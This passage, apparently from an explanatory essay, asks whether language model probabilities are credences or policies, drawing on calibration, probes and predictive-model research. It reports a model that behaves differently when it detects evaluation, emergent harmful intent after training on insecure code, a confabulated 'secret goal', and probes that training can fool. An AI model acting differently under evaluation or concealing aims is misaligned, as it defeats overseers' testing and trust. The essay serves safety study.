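| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Asking for four guesses greatly reduced the calibration error of every model except Claude 1, which improved less. But four of the five models had lower selective accuracy with stated confidence than with the share of samples. Stating probabilities mostly brought average confidence closer to accuracy and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the misconception questions, however, GPT-4's selective accuracy rose from 0.462 to 0.619 with four guesses, so the stated numbers contained useful information that the samples lacked. Its ECE fell from 0.445 to 0.198, which is still large.

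These results are often relevant to arguments about logits, but the researchers did not read logits from the closed models, because most of those models did not reveal them. The share of samples that give an answer is a rough estimate of that answer's output probability. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average. Taking 20 samples reduces this to 59%, but the researchers found that it did not meaningfully improve GPT-3.5's calibration.

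The sampling settings matter more for Claude. The researchers used its default top-p setting of 0.7, which limits each token to the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.7 and the alternative has 0.3, the software picks the first every time, so the samples would make the model look certain even though its logits gave that answer a probability of only 0.7.

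*Just Ask for Calibration* supports Christiano's view that a policy can be poorly calibrated without having lost knowledge. It doesn't show that the models kept everything they knew, because the researchers couldn't compare the closed models with their base versions. Christiano had also expected stated probabilities to be much worse than those read from a base model's logits, but the paper doesn't test that prediction for GPT-4.

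Stated confidence can also be less informative than output probabilities. In the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness, the output probabilities helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the stated confidence did not. Either, both or neither can contain information about a model's errors, so a user has to test the model on questions with known answers to find out which.

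### How training shapes stated confidence

A stated confidence is a string of tokens, so the model produces it with the same policy as any other text. Well-calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee well-calibrated written percentages, a possible link that the blogger dynomight asked about in the LessWrong discussion *Are language models good at making predictions*. Suppose people who write that they are 90% sure are right 75% of the time. A base model that predicts these writers perfectly will write "90%" as often as they do, so its token probabilities will be exactly right but its stated confidence will be 15 points too high. If writers round to the nearest 10%, the model will too, which limits how precise its stated probabilities can be.

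After supervised fine-tuning, the model tends to write the percentages its demonstrators would have written. After RLHF, it tends to write the percentages that the reward model scores highly, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models can favor high percentages even on bad answers. Only a reward such as RLCR's gives the model a direct incentive to write the true chance that its answer is right. Stating a probability of 0.9 in words therefore doesn't by itself make it closer to a belief than an output probability of 0.9.

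People's stated confidence also depends on incentives, as the history of weather forecasting shows. But we usually have other evidence about a person's beliefs, such as what they bet on or prepare for, and a listener who knows that a forecaster exaggerates can correct for it. With a language model, researchers first have to establish that it has a stable belief to report.

### What would make a number a credence?

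Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for internal representations (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) are also useful for judging outputs. Of the four, calibration tests come closest to measuring accuracy. But accuracy can't be sufficient for belief, because a table of past rainfall can give accurate probabilities and has no beliefs.

Coherence requires probabilities for related claims to fit together. Softmax makes the outputs for a single prompt sum to one, but it does not ensure coherence across prompts. A model could assign 0.7 to "yes" when asked whether it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 to "yes" when asked in a separate prompt whether it will stay dry. An agent that treated these numbers as fair prices would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. It would spend 1.30 and get back 1 whatever the weather.

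Some ways of extracting probabilities hide this kind of failure. Suppose a researcher takes the model's probabilities for the whole sentences "It will rain tomorrow" and "It will not rain tomorrow" and divides each by their total. The results sum to one by construction, so they can't reveal incoherence. The negative sentence is also one word longer, which tends to lower its probability regardless of how likely rain is.

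Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects. If one method of reading confidence works for trivia and another for medicine, each may have found a useful statistical pattern rather than a general way the model represents truth. Jin and colleagues found differences between trivia questions and answer letters that give reason for this concern, although they measured outputs, not internal representations.

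For the number to count as a belief, the model must use it to guide what it does. A belief should combine with the stakes to determine an action, so changing the stakes can change the action but should not change the belief. In the umbrella example, the best policy at a 0.3 chance of rain was to carry an umbrella. If getting wet were only as bad as carrying the umbrella for nothing, the best policy would be to leave it at home. The chance of rain is 0.3 in both cases, but the best policy's output for "umbrella" falls from 1 to 0.

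Researchers can test which reading fits an output by keeping the evidence in a prompt the same and changing only the penalty for each mistake. If the output changes with the penalties, it is behaving as part of a policy. If it stays fixed and also predicts how the model's choices change, it is more plausibly a credence. Passing a few such tests would not be conclusive, since a model can learn from text how a sensible person answers them.

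The same example shows why one cannot infer a belief from an action's probability without knowing the stakes. Suppose a hospital's model gives "urgent" a probability close to 1. Its estimate of the chance of an emergency may be 0.9. But if training penalised a missed emergency nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy would call any case urgent once that chance exceeded 0.1, so the estimate could also be 0.2.

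Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a belief is. On one view, a belief is a disposition to act and respond in certain ways, so a pattern across many responses could be enough. The single hidden number that Smolin and Wilder fitted to answers and decisions is evidence of this kind. On another view, a belief is an internal state that causes the behaviour, and researchers would have to find that state in the network. Keeling and Street's doubts about the usual measurements apply on both views, because a count that changes with the sampling temperature is a poor measure of either a disposition or an internal state.

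### What internal probes can add

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal activations, such as whether a sentence the network is reading is true. It can find information that the outputs do not express. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains why this could matter with an example from an earlier report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano and others. A network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen displaying it in front of the camera, the image may look the same as if the diamond were safe. The forecast can then be perfect without revealing whether the network has inferred that the diamond is gone.

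A probe might recover that inference, but its accuracy alone would not make it a measure of belief. Researchers usually train the probe with a proper loss on sentences they have labelled true or false. This training can calibrate the probe's outputs on similar sentences even if the network never uses the information. The probe may also have learned to detect what most people say rather than what is true. Testing it on sentences about popular misconceptions helps to distinguish the two, because common opinion is wrong there.

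To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers can alter the activations involved and see whether the model's answers, stated confidence and actions change together. Similar interventions have worked for character traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes earlier work that identified internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. When researchers strengthened these features, the model showed the corresponding trait. Features found in a base model also typically work in its post-trained version, which suggests that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built. This fits the view that reward training changes a model's choices more than its knowledge, but these experiments did not measure credences.

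Probes become less trustworthy once developers use them in training. A thought experiment in the comments under Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) compares two models with identical outputs. Developers reward the first whenever a probe classifies its internal state as truthful, and train the second only to copy the first's outputs. The commenter expects the first to score as more truthful on the probe, because it was trained to. The two models would be equally honest towards users, so at least one of the probe's readings would be misleading.

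### Are pure predictors safer?

Some alignment researchers prefer predictive outputs because they worry that a network could acquire aims of its own and act on them, and they think this is less likely with prediction. Another commenter under Christiano's post called RLHF less safe than prompting a base model, because a base model weights continuations roughly by how likely the real world is to produce them. Reward training moves the outputs away from that distribution.

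Suppose a predictor had an aim and raised the probability of a sentence that would persuade readers to further it. The probability would then exceed the sentence's true frequency, which increases the log loss, so training would push it back down. Pretraining also doesn't reward a prediction for making later text easier to predict, a property researchers call myopia. In reward training, the probabilities don't have to match any outside frequency, so an unusually high probability for a sentence may be what the developers wanted, or it may serve another aim that happens to earn the same reward.

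*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* builds a broader proposal on this argument. It defines a goal-agnostic system, roughly, as one with no preferences of its own about the world, and suggests that such systems might provide great capability without anyone first having to give a powerful optimiser the right values. The *FAQ* concedes that an agent built from a goal-agnostic predictor will almost certainly have goals. A predictor asked to continue the diary of a ruthless general will write ruthless plans, and software that carries out those plans will be as dangerous as if the predictor had wanted them carried out.

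A sceptical commenter in the LessWrong discussion, apparently Christiano, replied that developers know exactly what they optimised each kind of model for, either the log loss or an estimate of reward, but not what the model is optimising internally. A network with ambitious goals could make accurate predictions because accurate networks survive training. The commenter also saw no reason why predicting human demonstrators should lack a safety property that predicting internet text has, since both use the log loss.

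Defenders of prediction answered that pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, so a base model is more likely to have learned its intended target. They added that a fine-tuned model may reproduce its raters' biases without our knowing whether it represents them as true. These arguments are reasonable grounds for trusting a base model's outputs more on familiar text. They are weaker evidence against hidden aims, because internet text is full of people who plan ahead, and a network that predicts them well may learn to plan.

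Training pushes harder against distortions that it tests more often. Suppose a sentence should have a probability of 0.01 in a certain context, but a network gives it 0.10. The expected log loss in that context rises by 0.071. If the context makes up one in a million positions in the training text, the average loss rises by only 0.00000007. Training still pushes against the distortion whenever the context appears, but nothing corrects it if the context never appears. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that if all we know about a model is that developers trained it to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be anything.

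### Conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think that prediction is the most promising starting point. They say a language model might be, among other things, a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimises its own loss, a deceptive agent seeking power or a predictive model of the world. All of these could produce similar outputs on ordinary text. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a network's acquired aims to match its training objective, and they argue that prediction presents the easiest version they know of because its objective is so simple. The calibration measurements can't confirm this argument.

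On one account, a language model predicts the world as seen through a "camera". The camera is the whole process by which events lead to web pages, which developers then collect, filter and turn into tokens. A prompt is an observation through this camera, from which the model infers what the world is probably like and predicts what text comes next. If a prompt reports that a researcher has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about the researcher may infer a move back home to family. A model with the information that the researcher grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake instead.

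A user can condition the model only on observable text, not on how that text was produced. A prompt in the style of a newspaper article is compatible with a real article, a forgery or a novel, and the model's outputs average over these possibilities. An output of 0.7 may therefore be accurate under a hypothesis the user did not intend. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about prompts that lead the model to predict what another AI system would write. If that system were malicious, a perfectly calibrated predictor would write malicious text.

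Hubinger and colleagues' predictive account includes some reward-trained models. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a possible way of conditioning the base model, following the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues. The trained outputs would then be both a policy and a set of predictions, but ordinary rewards rarely meet the conditions this requires. Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether the predictive account is the best one for RLHF.

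Marks and colleagues extend the simulator account to current AI assistants by proposing that post-training refines one of the characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant. On this view, a high probability for A is close to a prediction that the Assistant would say A. The Assistant might say A with complete confidence while another character would be unsure, so the probability is not the network's credence in A. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a story, but are more doubtful about ascribing them to the network.

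Marks and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from how training generalises. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Models didn't show this broader change when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting an unrequested flaw is evidence of a malicious character, while inserting a requested one is evidence of an obedient one. These results fit the idea that post-training updates a prediction about a character. They don't show that the resulting probabilities are calibrated, even as predictions about the Assistant.

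The account also gives a reason to be careful with apparent confessions. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it, including a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and asked what made it different from other assistants. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model was writing as a stock character. A high probability for "paperclips" after that opening is therefore poor evidence that the model has that goal, though it is good evidence of what the model will write there. They leave open whether the network also has some agency of its own, beyond that of the Assistant character.

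### What the policy reading allows

The policy reading avoids these questions about belief and aims, and it is useful even if nobody answers them. It lets a tester estimate how often the model will take an action, including one too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Suppose an agent's next token is a choice between running a safe command and a destructive one, and the destructive command has an output of 0.00001. In n independent uses of the same prompt, the chance of at least one destructive command is

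1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

The chance that the command appears at least once is 63% over 100,000 uses and more than 99.99% over a million. A tester would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, but could read the logit with one calculation. Access to logits is therefore useful in practice even when a model's outputs are useless as forecasts.

The probability of most actions is harder to measure, because a model can carry them out in many ways. The tester has to add up the probabilities of all commands that would do the same damage. If the model reasons first, the probability of each command also depends on the reasoning. Suppose a command has a probability of 0.000001 after 99 of 100 sampled passages of reasoning and 0.1 after the remaining one. The average is about 0.001. A tester who missed that one passage would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

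Sampling settings can change a rare action's frequency by several orders of magnitude. The table assumes two options, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 at a temperature of 1.

| Sampling setting | Chance of the rare action |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.031 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 0 |

The network is the same in every row, so its beliefs, if it has any, should be the same too. An estimate of behaviour therefore has to use the same settings as the deployed software.

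A test that reads a model's output probabilities also has to use the right prompts. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a phrase after which the model takes a harmful action 20% of the time, and the model never takes it otherwise. The overall rate is 1 in 5,000. A tester who reads the exact probabilities on 500 randomly chosen conversations has a 61% chance of drawing none with the phrase, and would then report a rate of zero.

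Random samples of real conversations are still better than artificial tests if a model can tell the two apart. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it. Its outputs in an obvious test would have accurately measured its policy for tests but misled researchers about how it writes code for users.
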